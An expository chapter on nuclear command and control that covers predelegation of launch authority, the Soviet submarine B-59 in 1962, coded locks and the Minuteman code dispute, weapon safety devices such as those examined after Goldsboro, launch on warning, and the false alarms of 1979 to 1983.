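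These documents stayed secret for decades. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* (1968) included Rostow's remark about danger but left out the three proposals he was discussing. The full text was released only in 2012, nine years after the first request. When officials released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, they withheld some passages, apparently because the Defense Department said these related to war plans still in effect. Nobody outside government knows what Johnson's advisers meant by a "limited response", or whether President Nixon kept the 1968 policy. Feaver and Geers cite a report that in 1976 the United States planned to revoke some or all of the predelegation arrangements made in the 1950s. Planners were still discussing predelegation as an option in the 1980s. It is not publicly known whether any such authority exists today.

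### What a commander needs in order to act alone

The argument for predelegation starts from the risk of decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership or cuts it off from its forces. A government could try to build communications that survive any attack, but Feaver and Geers think this would be prohibitively expensive, if it were possible at all. Presidential succession may be too slow. Command could instead pass automatically to the defence secretary and then down through the senior officers, but the courts might reject that, and whenever a communications link failed and came back, two people could each think they were in charge. Advance orders from the lawful president avoid most of these problems and cost almost nothing.

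Giving several commanders authority in advance works like the extra channels described earlier, where any one is enough. Suppose that after an attack each of seven commanders has an even chance of being alive and in touch with the forces. The chance that at least one of them can order retaliation is 1 − 0.5⁷, or over 99 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a president alone. Now suppose that each holder of authority has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of giving a wrongful order. Over 50 years the risk is about 0.5 per cent with one holder and 3.4 per cent with seven. These figures are invented, and they assume that the commanders' fates and mistakes are independent, but they illustrate how sharing authority makes both retaliation and a wrongful order more likely.

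The more serious difficulty is that no safeguard further down the chain can catch a wrongful order. Predelegation is meant for when Washington cannot reach the commander, so the commander must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order, including any codes that release the weapons. Feaver and Geers argue that the commander can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below. A crew cannot check whether the president is unreachable, or whether the attack the commander describes has happened. Ensuring that the weapons are never used wrongfully then depends on the commander's integrity and judgement.

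Some of the early holders of this authority gave reason for concern. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. None of the emergencies in Bundy's later summary covers a strike on the Soviet Union before it has attacked. Eisenhower seems to have understood that written terms were not enough. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to brief the commanders in person so that all would be "of one mind" about the letter and the spirit of the orders. He was confident that the commanders would stay within their orders.

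Secrecy could weaken deterrence, because predelegation deters a decapitating strike only if the enemy suspects it exists. But the more the enemy knows about it, the easier it is to defeat. Predelegation also offended allied governments, American voters and others whose support mattered. Eisenhower and his successors kept it almost entirely secret, leaving Moscow to guess.

The case for giving authority in advance was much stronger for air defence. A nuclear-armed interceptor missile has only a few minutes in which it can hit a bomber, so waiting for the president may mean losing the shot. The harm from a mistake is also smaller, though still serious. Feaver and Geers note that defensive warheads would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, whereas offensive ones would have landed on enemy territory and put the enemy under heavy pressure to escalate. Under the decision rule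 for acting on uncertain evidence, weaker evidence can justify firing in air defence because the loss from acting wrongly is lower and the loss from holding back is higher. According to Bundy, Eisenhower similarly considered the decision much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. Canadians living under the flight paths might have considered it more serious, and the United States had to negotiate an agreement with Canada about using these weapons over Canadian territory.

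### When states hand over the ability to fire

Authority is permission to use a weapon, while ability means having the weapon, the codes and everything else needed to fire it. Eisenhower's commanders had both, within limits, but a commander can have one without the other. Much of the research on other countries concerns ability.

Feaver's original scheme had two types of command system. In an assertive system, the leadership keeps tight control, and the force stays inert if no orders arrive. In a delegative system, the people who hold the weapons can fire them even if the leadership is gone. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, objects that this scheme covers only whether a state delegates, when the useful question is at what point in a crisis it does so. He adds a middle type, conditional control, and describes what each type looks like in practice.

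| Type | When ability passes down | Administrative controls | Physical controls | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Commanders can use the weapons at any time | Weapons assembled and mounted | Few or none |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Central in peacetime, then dispersed | Parts stored close together | Can be bypassed, if present |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Central throughout | Parts stored apart | Extensive, such as coded locks |

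Under delegative control, a state accepts some risk of accidental and unauthorised use every day. Assertive control avoids most of that risk, but may leave the state unable to reply after an enemy's first strike. The dangers of conditional control all arise together in a crisis, although it looks like a sensible compromise in peacetime. Arceneaux lists three dangers, the first being that an adversary may take the assembly of weapons as preparation for an attack. The second is that officers gain influence over nuclear decisions just when political leaders may be trying to calm the crisis. The third is that the handover happens when each side is least sure what the other is doing.

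Narang goes further and argues that every state delegates the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, since leaders do not fly the bombers or launch the missiles themselves. This is true almost by definition, but it is useful because it shifts the question to when the handover happens. He also finds cases between early and late handover. South Africa kept its six weapons disassembled, and assembling them required political, military and scientific representatives. If it had been losing a war, it planned to show a weapon to Western governments or test one, hoping to draw the United States in. It might never have given its armed forces control of a usable weapon.

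Narang classes Britain as a peacetime delegator because its missile submarines carry everything their crews need to launch, and he puts the American submarines of the Cold War in the same group. Such states trust their procedures and their people. But a state may also delegate in peacetime because it expects its command system to fail as soon as fighting starts. Narang suggests that Pakistan may briefly have been in that position after its 1998 nuclear tests, when it entered the Kargil conflict with India without a dedicated nuclear command system. The two cases would occupy the same row of the table but pose very different risks, so the timing of delegation is a poor guide to danger unless we also know why the state chose it.

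Narang places present-day Pakistan among the states that delegate early in a crisis. In peacetime it appears to keep its weapons disassembled and under central control. But it relies on short-range nuclear weapons to deter an Indian conventional invasion, and that threat is credible only if units near the front can fire before Indian attacks cut them off. Troops with little experience of handling live nuclear weapons would receive them during a war. Narang thinks India may belong in the same group, but he is less sure. If he is right about both, the two countries could disperse their weapons in the same crisis, each watching the other do so. China, by contrast, seems to delegate only very late, trusting that it could assemble and launch its weapons even after a nuclear attack.

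Russia is harder to classify. Arceneaux classes it as conditional. The president decides on nuclear use, and the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff take part in the procedure. Early in a crisis, Russia would probably move warheads from 12 central storage sites to bases and remove technical locks. Arceneaux therefore concludes that approaching one of Russia's red lines in the war in Ukraine makes nuclear use more likely, even if nobody crosses it. His description fits Russia's shorter-range weapons, but his claim that Russia keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime cannot be true of the long-range missiles it holds on alert. One country can run several systems at once, as the United States did when it locked some weapons and left others usable by their crews.

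All these classifications rest on doctrine, storage practices and inference. States rarely leave their peacetime posture, so outsiders have seldom seen a handover.

### A nuclear torpedo off Cuba

In October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines sailed from the Kola Peninsula for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. These instructions gave them authority in advance for that circumstance only, but because the weapons were on board, the captains were able to fire them in many other circumstances.

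American ships were trying to force the submarines to the surface. On 24 October the United States sent out a notice, including to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, that its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal to surface. The Soviet commanders later said they never received the notice. A crew under water would have had to judge from the sound alone whether the explosions were a signal or an attack.

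One of the submarines, B-59, ran its batteries flat and surfaced among American ships and aircraft on the night of 27 October. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. His only known public account is a 1997 talk, translated by the National Security Archive (2022). He described searchlights, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire, and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who at first could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it.

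Arkhipov presented this as something that might have happened. He did not describe his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting a newspaper headline. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the story as fact in 2012. In his version, Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals officer on B-59, had said earlier that Savitsky ordered the torpedo assembled and declared that they would sink the Americans. Two other B-59 officers later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the weapon.

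None of these four men saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the conning tower, and the National Security Archive calls Orlov's account controversial. Other submarine commanders reportedly doubted that Savitsky would have given such an order. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention any incident on B-59. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that they meant to keep it secret, but the omission would also be consistent with a less serious incident. The rule for firing is also disputed. In the popular version, repeated in Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59*, the three senior officers on board all had to agree, whereas the instructions described above went to the captains.

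Even on the least disputed facts, Captain Savitsky had a nuclear weapon, was out of touch with Moscow, and for a few minutes was probably unsure whether he was at war. Firing would have broken the instruction about a holed hull, but he might well have believed that the circumstances justified it. Advance authority depends on how its holder judges the situation, and Savitsky was judging his amid searchlights and gunfire. In Ketov's account, the order never reached the torpedo officer because a signaller and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. That gave Arkhipov, still on the tower, time to see that the Americans were signalling and to call the captain back.

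## Locks, codes and safety devices in nuclear weapons

American designers tried to stop an officer who wrongly believes that war has begun from firing a nuclear weapon. They developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. They also added devices to prevent accidental detonation in crashes, fires and lightning strikes. These measures all serve the "never" side of the dilemma, but most of them add something that has to go right before the weapon can work.

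### The decision to lock the weapons in Europe

By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Western Europe, many of them for allied forces to use in a war. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or a deranged person might try to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

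On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order appears in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), together with a memorandum from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty:

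1. stop a single "psychotic" individual
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
4. make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it

He thought existing measures had already achieved the first aim, at least in part. The last aim would require weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

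The hardware was simple. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. On bombs that were hard to modify, technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device for the Davy Crockett, which was among the easiest weapons to lose because it was so small and so likely to be near the front line. The programme would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

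Later designs moved the lock into the weapon's own electronics, deep enough that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to reach it. Codes grew from three or four digits to six and then twelve. Newer locks accept several kinds of code, including one that disables the weapon, and they stop working after too many wrong tries.

Limiting the number of tries matters because a short code is easy to guess. Someone who could try one four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. With twelve digits and, say, five tries, the chance of guessing correctly is five in a trillion. The drawback for the always side is that a legitimate crew could lock itself out. If a crew mistyped the code one time in 20, and each mistake was independent, it would use up all five tries about once in three million times. But a crew that had received the wrong code would fail every time,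 so sending out the right codes matters more than typing them carefully.

### Holding a weapon without being able to use it

From the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material built in instead of in a separate capsule, so anyone who held one had all of its parts. The permissive action link (PAL) again separated possession from use by requiring a code, which headquarters could send by radio in seconds instead of flying a capsule across an ocean. Possession and use can also be separated between states. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had a very large nuclear arsenal on its territory but depended on Russian-controlled codes and command systems to use it. A lock of this kind mainly delays use, since a state with weapons experts might eventually rebuild what it had seized.

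Wiesner acknowledged that a locked weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from a higher headquarters. The seriousness of this problem would depend on who held the codes and how many different ones there were. In the simplest case, he argued, any channel that could carry an order to fire could also carry the code. This is a good argument for a unit that would wait for an order anyway, because the code adds only a few characters to a message that has to get through. It is weaker for a unit expected to act under advance authority after losing contact, because the lock would block the use that the president had permitted.

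Wiesner answered that in an emergency headquarters could give the code to the American custodian with the unit, which would restore the old readiness. Because this would also restore the old risk, a PAL protects most in peacetime, and its protection in a crisis depends on how early the leadership releases the codes. According to the article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards similarly concentrate on the period before the president authorises nuclear use, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a limited strike.

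Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force changes the Minuteman launch codes every year. The work takes up to 20 hours at a launch site and requires extra guards, while the missile crews stay on alert.

### The Minuteman code of eight zeros

Kennedy's order covered weapons assigned to NATO, so it left out the long-range missiles in the United States. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missile until they had considered a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, defense secretary at the time, later recalled making sure that the missiles got locks.

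Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, gave a different account in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). He wrote that the locks existed but that Strategic Air Command had quietly set them all to 00000000, because it worried more about a lock interfering with a wartime order than about an unauthorised launch. Crews following the launch checklist had to check that nobody had dialled in any other digits. When Blair told McNamara this, the former secretary said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

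The Air Force told the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with passages from Air Force manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches would be set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". The launch checklist of the time had no step for entering a code, and the crew unlocked the missiles by turning a switch. The zeros were therefore apparently not just a resting position that the crew replaced with a real code before launch. A version of the checklist dated March 1978 added a step for entering an unlock code.

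Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. According to the passage he quotes, the command planned to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it in the launch order instead. This means that the centres had held the code until then, whatever its digits were. Blair's own service, which the National Park Service dates to 1972 to 1974, covers only part of the disputed period, but the documents support his main claim that before 1977 two officers needed no code from outside. They still needed each other's key and the agreement of a second launch centre.

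According to the official history, the locks were activated because Strategic Air Command wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift. This would break the rule that two people must watch each other, so the command needed another safeguard. Blair adds that it was trying to save money by employing fewer crews. The command had resisted a real code as a threat to readiness, but accepted one when the code made the force cheaper to run. In 2004 Blair described his warnings about terrorists seizing a launch centre and then noted that the locks were activated in 1977, which suggests a larger role for his campaign than the official history supports.

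### Two people, and the right people

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. A report by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, recommended the rule in October 1961, along with coded locks. If one officer in 1,000 would fire without orders and commanders pair officers at random, both members of a pair will be willing about once in a million pairings. The real chance of unauthorized firing is higher, because one officer might deceive or threaten the other. Both officers can also make the same honest mistake, such as believing a false message.

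The two-person rule makes it less certain that a weapon will be launched when ordered, since both people must be present, fit and willing. A relief crew or a second launch centre can make up for most of that loss. A bigger weakness is that people break the rule. Blair says that Minuteman officers had violated it "all along" by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force chose to ignore this. He also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, some of them intentional breaches of safety rules.

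Screening is meant to keep unsuitable people away from the weapons. Under the American Personnel Reliability Program, supervisors and medical staff continually review each person's conduct, health and trustworthiness, both at work and at home. Officially, removal from the programme is not a punishment, which should make people more willing to admit to a problem. Because the programme kept disqualifying people, the services needed a steady supply of trained replacements. This burdens staffing and budgets more than readiness, as long as the replacements exist.

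Missile submarines relied on people rather than locks for longer than other forces did. For many of the US Navy's other weapons, the local commander kept a removable part until it was time to fire. The National Security Archive reports that this was considered "intolerable" for submarine missiles because of the "penalty to readiness". A submarine may also be out of contact when the order comes, and at sea it is much harder to seize than a bunker in West Germany. So American and British submarines carried everything they needed to launch, and relied for safety on procedures that required several crew members to cooperate.

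Those procedures could fail for technical reasons as well as human ones. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch it by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. By the late 1990s, American submarine crews also needed a code from outside the submarine to open a safe holding a key required for launch. As far as is publicly known, Britain has kept the older arrangement.

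### When nobody means to fire

Sealed-pit weapons made accidents more dangerous, because a crashed bomber now carried complete bombs. In most designs, a shell of high explosive squeezes the nuclear material and must be set off at many points almost at once. A fire or a bullet would normally set it off at only one. A weapon is "one-point safe" if a detonation starting at one point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Once designers have found a shape that works, this protection barely compromises the "always" requirement, because it does not interfere with a proper firing signal. The ordinary explosive can still go off, as it did in the bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, scattering plutonium without a nuclear explosion.

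One-point safety also does not help if the weapon's own firing system operates. That nearly happened on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes Sandia's later review of the bomb that came closer to exploding. That bomb's devices behaved as follows.

| Device | What it was meant to respond to | What happened |
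|---|---|---|
| Safing pin | A crew member pulling a cord in the cockpit | The twisting aircraft pulled it out |
| Generator | The bomb leaving the aircraft | Supplied power as the bomb fell out |
| Pressure switches | Falling to a set height | Operated |
| Parachute and timer | A normal drop, clear of the aircraft | Opened and ran |
| Batteries | Earlier steps in the drop | Switched on |
| Crush switch | Hitting the ground | Sent the firing signal |
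| Ready-safe switch | A 28-volt signal controlled from the cockpit | Stayed at "safe" |

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). By his count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). But a Sandia engineer said in a film Wellerstein describes that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed.

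Both descriptions are fair. Most of the devices detected whether the bomb was falling as it would in an attack. Once the pin was out, they gave almost no independent protection in this kind of accident, because the crash produced the same conditions. Only the pin and the ready-safe switch were supposed to depend on a person's intent to detonate the bomb, and the breakup of the aircraft had removed the pin.

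The ready-safe switch was not very reliable either. In the film, Sandia's engineers mention some 30 incidents in which such switches had operated by mistake. Nobody can turn that into a probability for Goldsboro without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the other bomb's parachute never opened, so the timer did not start the high-voltage battery. The impact with the ground turned the indicator of the bomb's ready-safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts that would have had to close. The crash could therefore defeat the switch, which was the only device that had kept the first bomb from detonating.

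The cord attached to the safing pin shows that safety and readiness do not always conflict. It let the crew arm a bomb from the cockpit, but an aircraft breaking apart could also pull it. General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about these cords in 1959 for operational reasons, and a programme to remove them was under way when the B-52 crashed. Another improvement was a separate cockpit switch that required a second crew member to confirm the intention to release a nuclear bomb.

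### From one in a million to one in a billion

For years the military specified a one-in-a-million limit on premature detonation without making clear what the number applied to. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer who worked on weapon safety, traces the change to Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's committee for dealing with the Atomic Energy Commission. Walske pointed out that if the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 could have about a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident.

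Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set new, separate limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before and after launch. Before launch, the limit was one in a million for a weapon in an accident and one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. For 10,000 weapons in normal conditions, the total chance would be about one in 100,000, which Walske considered politically acceptable. After launch, the limit was one in 10,000 until the warhead received its final arming signal. Walske expected the new limits not to increase development time or cost, based on informal discussions with staff from the Atomic Energy Commission and the laboratories.

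No test programme could demonstrate such figures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a detonation in an accident was below one in a million, engineers would have to put about three million weapons through realistic accidents without a detonation. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not predict what level of damage would set off the weapons then in service. Because they could not measure the risk, they needed a design that would behave predictably in an accident.

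Designers put the parts needed for detonation inside an exclusion region, a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) explains that a perfect barrier would make the weapon useless, so the barrier needs gates. These are the two independent switches already mentioned, one for human intent and one for the expected flight path. Engineers call them strong links because they are built to survive severe shock, heat and voltage.

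A strong link opens only to its own pattern of long and short pulses, and a wrong pattern makes it lock. The Goldsboro switch, by contrast, needed only 28 volts, which a crossed wire might have supplied. A sequence of 24 long or short pulses can form almost 17 million patterns, and designers choose ones that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The patterns were not secret. They protect against accidents, while the coded lock is meant to keep out a person who knows the pattern.

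In a hot enough fire, even a strong link will eventually fail. The weapon therefore also contains weak links, parts that it needs to detonate but that fail under less stress. For example, the capacitor that stores the firing charge can be made to fail before the strong link does. By the time the strong link might open by accident, the weapon can no longer fire. Engineers place the two kinds of link close together so that they heat up together.

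### What each safeguard costs in readiness

Weak links could in principle turn a working weapon into a dud, but they respond to conditions that a weapon should not meet on its way to a target. Like the other accident devices, they exploit physical differences between a crash and a deliberate attack, so better engineering can improve safety without making a proper launch less likely to succeed. These devices have other drawbacks. Insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident, is heavier and bulkier than ordinary explosive, and designers cannot fit it into every weapon. Department of Defense rules therefore call for advanced safety technology as far as is practical, "consistent with cost and operational feasibility".

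Some safeguards against deliberate misuse have few drawbacks. In the 1980s, the Army planned Pershing II missile exercises that would run the countdown to one second before take-off, to reduce human error in a real launch. Stevens objected that this made a deliberate unauthorised launch easier. An Army captain solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal, so the crews could keep their realistic practice.

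A coded lock guards against unauthorized use, but it can also block authorized use if the code has to come from somewhere an enemy can cut off. No feature of the missile or the warhead can distinguish an honest officer who has lost contact from a dishonest one who claims to have lost it. This drawback is small if the force would wait for a message anyway, and large if it is supposed to retaliate without one. The capsules of the early bombs and the removable part rejected for submarines hindered authorized use even more, because someone had to deliver or fit an object before the weapon could fire.

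The largest compromise on safety was keeping fully assembled weapons ready for use. A 1987 Sandia review concluded that as long as the military deployed assembled weapons on combat-ready systems, nobody could claim to be doing everything possible to make them safe. Officials sometimes gave up readiness for safety. In 1990, after Sandia's directors testified to Congress about the safety of the nuclear missiles carried by B-52s on alert, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned crews from loading the missiles on those bombers in peacetime.

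## Minutes to decide: alert forces, missile warning and false alarms

Missiles in silos cannot be called back after launch, as bombers can, and an attacker who knows where the silos are may destroy the missiles before they launch. A president who wants to fire them in response to an attack therefore has to decide within minutes, based on a warning.

### Half an hour from launch to impact

A missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take only half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). For American silo missiles to leave before the warheads land, every step from detection to launch has to fit into that time. Estimates in Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) yield a rough schedule for an attack from Russian territory.

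| Minutes after the enemy's launch | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Satellites detect the launch, and NORAD assesses the data and briefs the leadership |
| 10 to 20 | The president joins a conference, hears the options and decides |
| 20 to 30 | Officers transmit the order, and crews launch the missiles |
| About 30 | The first warheads land |

Other estimates divide the half hour differently. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist, counts two minutes to launch land-based missiles and twelve to launch submarine missiles, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else. Bruce Blair, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), thought the war room would carry out an order "in a minute or so", after which Minuteman missiles would launch in two minutes and submarine missiles in 15. By these figures, a president could wait somewhat longer than Ford's schedule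 allows. The submarines' slower launch matters less because an attack on the silos would not destroy submarines hidden at sea.

The ten minutes in the middle have to cover both the briefing and the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders use the conference to describe the possible attack and explain the options. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Admiral James Winnefeld, a former head of NORAD, writes that staff must first reach the president and confirm his or her identity. He says the president then needs to hear what the attacker may intend, how many civilians each option would kill, where the fallout would drift and how allies might react. Advisers may be hard to find. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said of the system,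 "It's not designed to debate the decision."

A submarine attack would leave no time for a decision if the missiles flew for 15 minutes and detection, assessment and transmission took as long as in Ford's schedule. Officers would presumably hurry these steps, but to do so they would have to leave something out.

Having five minutes instead of ten makes officers more likely both to reject genuine warnings and to accept false ones, even with the same sensors and people. If each of the invented checks used earlier takes three minutes, officers can run three checks in ten minutes and act if two agree, but in five minutes they can run only one. The share of genuine warnings they reject then rises from about 0.1 to 2 per cent, and the share of false ones they accept rises from 2.8 to 10 per cent.

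### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. American officials usually prefer the term "launch under attack". The practice serves the always side of the dilemma because silos cannot move, so launching their missiles is the surest way to save those missiles from the attack. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, Blair said the quick-response protocol dates from the early 1960s, when planners realised that ballistic missiles might destroy the command system before it could respond. The Institute for Defense Analyses still lists this danger among the reasons for being able to use nuclear weapons promptly. It argues that a president can always wait and gather more information, but that waiting could sometimes leave the country in a graver position.

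Launching early does nothing to stop the incoming warheads. Its value lies mostly in deterrence.

People disagree about whether the United States has a policy of launching on warning or only the ability to do so. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls launch under attack a policy but defines it as an option. Ford thinks much of the disagreement comes from people talking past each other. In the late Cold War, crews could reportedly launch about 90 per cent of the Minuteman force within three minutes of an authenticated order. The Soviet Union first showed in 1982 that it could launch a long-range missile on warning. Both countries also spent heavily on submarines, and the Soviet Union on mobile missiles, so that they would not have to launch on warning. Richard Perle, then an assistant secretary of defense, said in 1982 that launch on warning "is not and never has been U.S. policy", because a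 leader would have too little time to decide well.

Some of the harshest early critics of launch on warning were nuclear strategists with no sympathy for disarmament. When Senator William Fulbright promoted it as an alternative to missile defence, Albert Wohlstetter replied that it would make war by mistake more likely. Herman Kahn doubted that it would even deter an attack, because an enemy might find a way to defeat the sensors, or might not believe that a president would start a nuclear war on evidence that could be wrong. He suspected that such schemes were a façade and that "the buttons are not really connected".

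Blair's objection is harder to answer because it does not depend on official policy. He argued that the command system was more vulnerable than the weapons. Submarines might survive a large attack, but the communications needed to direct a full retaliation probably would not, and war plans required the forces to hit a great many targets. A president would therefore face strong pressure to launch early, whatever the doctrine. Blair (2018) warned again in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the launch protocol could push a president into a hasty decision to retaliate. If Blair is right, buying more submarines does little to relieve the time pressure unless the government also protects its communications with them.

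Launch on warning also depends far more on the sensors than a policy of waiting does, because the president must decide on sensor data alone, before explosions, or their absence, show whether the warning was true. That data must be fast, complete and almost never wrong. The main protection against error is to compare two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket soon after liftoff. According to Ford, their arrival in the 1970s gave the United States about 15 more minutes of warning of a Soviet missile attack and a second source to compare with radar. But a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so confirmation arrives after part of the decision time has passed.

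### Three false alarms

On three occasions between 1979 and 1983, warning systems reported large or growing missile attacks that were not happening.

| Date | What the system showed | Cause | Duration | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet attack | Test data in the live American warning system | About six minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
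| 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in changing numbers | A faulty computer chip at NORAD | A few minutes | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflecting off clouds towards a Soviet satellite | About 23 minutes until the officer on duty felt sure | His judgement, then the absence of any impact |

In 1979 test data designed to look like a real Soviet attack appeared on the operational displays at NORAD and other command posts. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Meanwhile, officers contacted the warning sites directly and found that none had detected anything. NORAD later built a separate test centre so that staff would not have to run such tests on the live system.

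The alarm the following June began in the communications equipment. NORAD continually sent messages to other commands to confirm that the lines were working. These messages had a field for the number of incoming missiles, normally filled with zeros. A 46-cent chip failed and began putting twos among the zeros. Strategic Air Command's displays showed two missiles and then a couple of hundred, and bomber crews started their engines. The displays at different command posts didn't match, and NORAD's sensors had detected no launches. The same fault set off another alarm three days later. Engineers then removed the missile count from the line-check messages.

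Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the 1983 alarm came. The system reported one American launch and then four more, with the highest level of confidence. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but by Petrov's own account he telephoned them to report a malfunction. He later said that he had never been certain, and that he relaxed only when the missiles should have landed and had not.

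Ford uses Scott Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls" to describe the difficulty of interpreting such events. Close calls might show that the system catches its errors, or that it keeps producing them and will one day miss one.

The two American alarms are good evidence that the safeguards worked. Officers followed a standing procedure, compared the displays with the sensors and found the mistake before anyone asked the president to decide. The organisation then corrected the specific fault behind each alarm. Even in the Soviet case, assessing the satellite data was Petrov's job, and his report was one step among several. His superiors, the radar operators and finally the political leaders would all have had to make mistakes before a missile was launched.

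Sagan gives luck a larger role. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave no slack for improvising. Sagan argues that the American warning system became more like this with the arrival of computers, better sensors and the ability to launch on warning. The false alarms support him. The 1979 error came from a test and the 1980 error from messages used to check the lines, so each began in something meant to make the system more reliable. Correcting the first fault did not prevent the second. The Soviet alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, when relations were bad. Petrov thought that other officers on the rota, who had purely military training, might have passed the warning on as real.

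Counting false alarms cannot settle how likely each one was to end in a launch, because a short record without a launch is weak evidence. Three alarms would all end safely about 97% of the time if each had a one-in-100 chance of ending in a launch, and still about 51% of the time if each had a one-in-five chance.

In the American cases, officers could quickly check the warning against an independent source, and a less gifted officer would probably have reached the same conclusion. In the Soviet case, the independent source was ground radar, which could not yet have seen real missiles. The lack of a radar detection therefore proved little, and Petrov had to guess, which he did correctly. But even the 1979 American alarm took six minutes to clear up, which is more than half the decision time in Ford's schedule and could have been all of it in a submarine attack.

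### De-alerting and the danger of a race

Leaders may have to act on a missile warning before they can check it. One remedy is de-alerting, which means changing weapons so that crews need hours, days or longer to launch them, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles. Once that delay exceeds the flight time of the enemy's missiles, a false alarm cannot cause a launch, because the alarm will have proved false before any weapon is ready.

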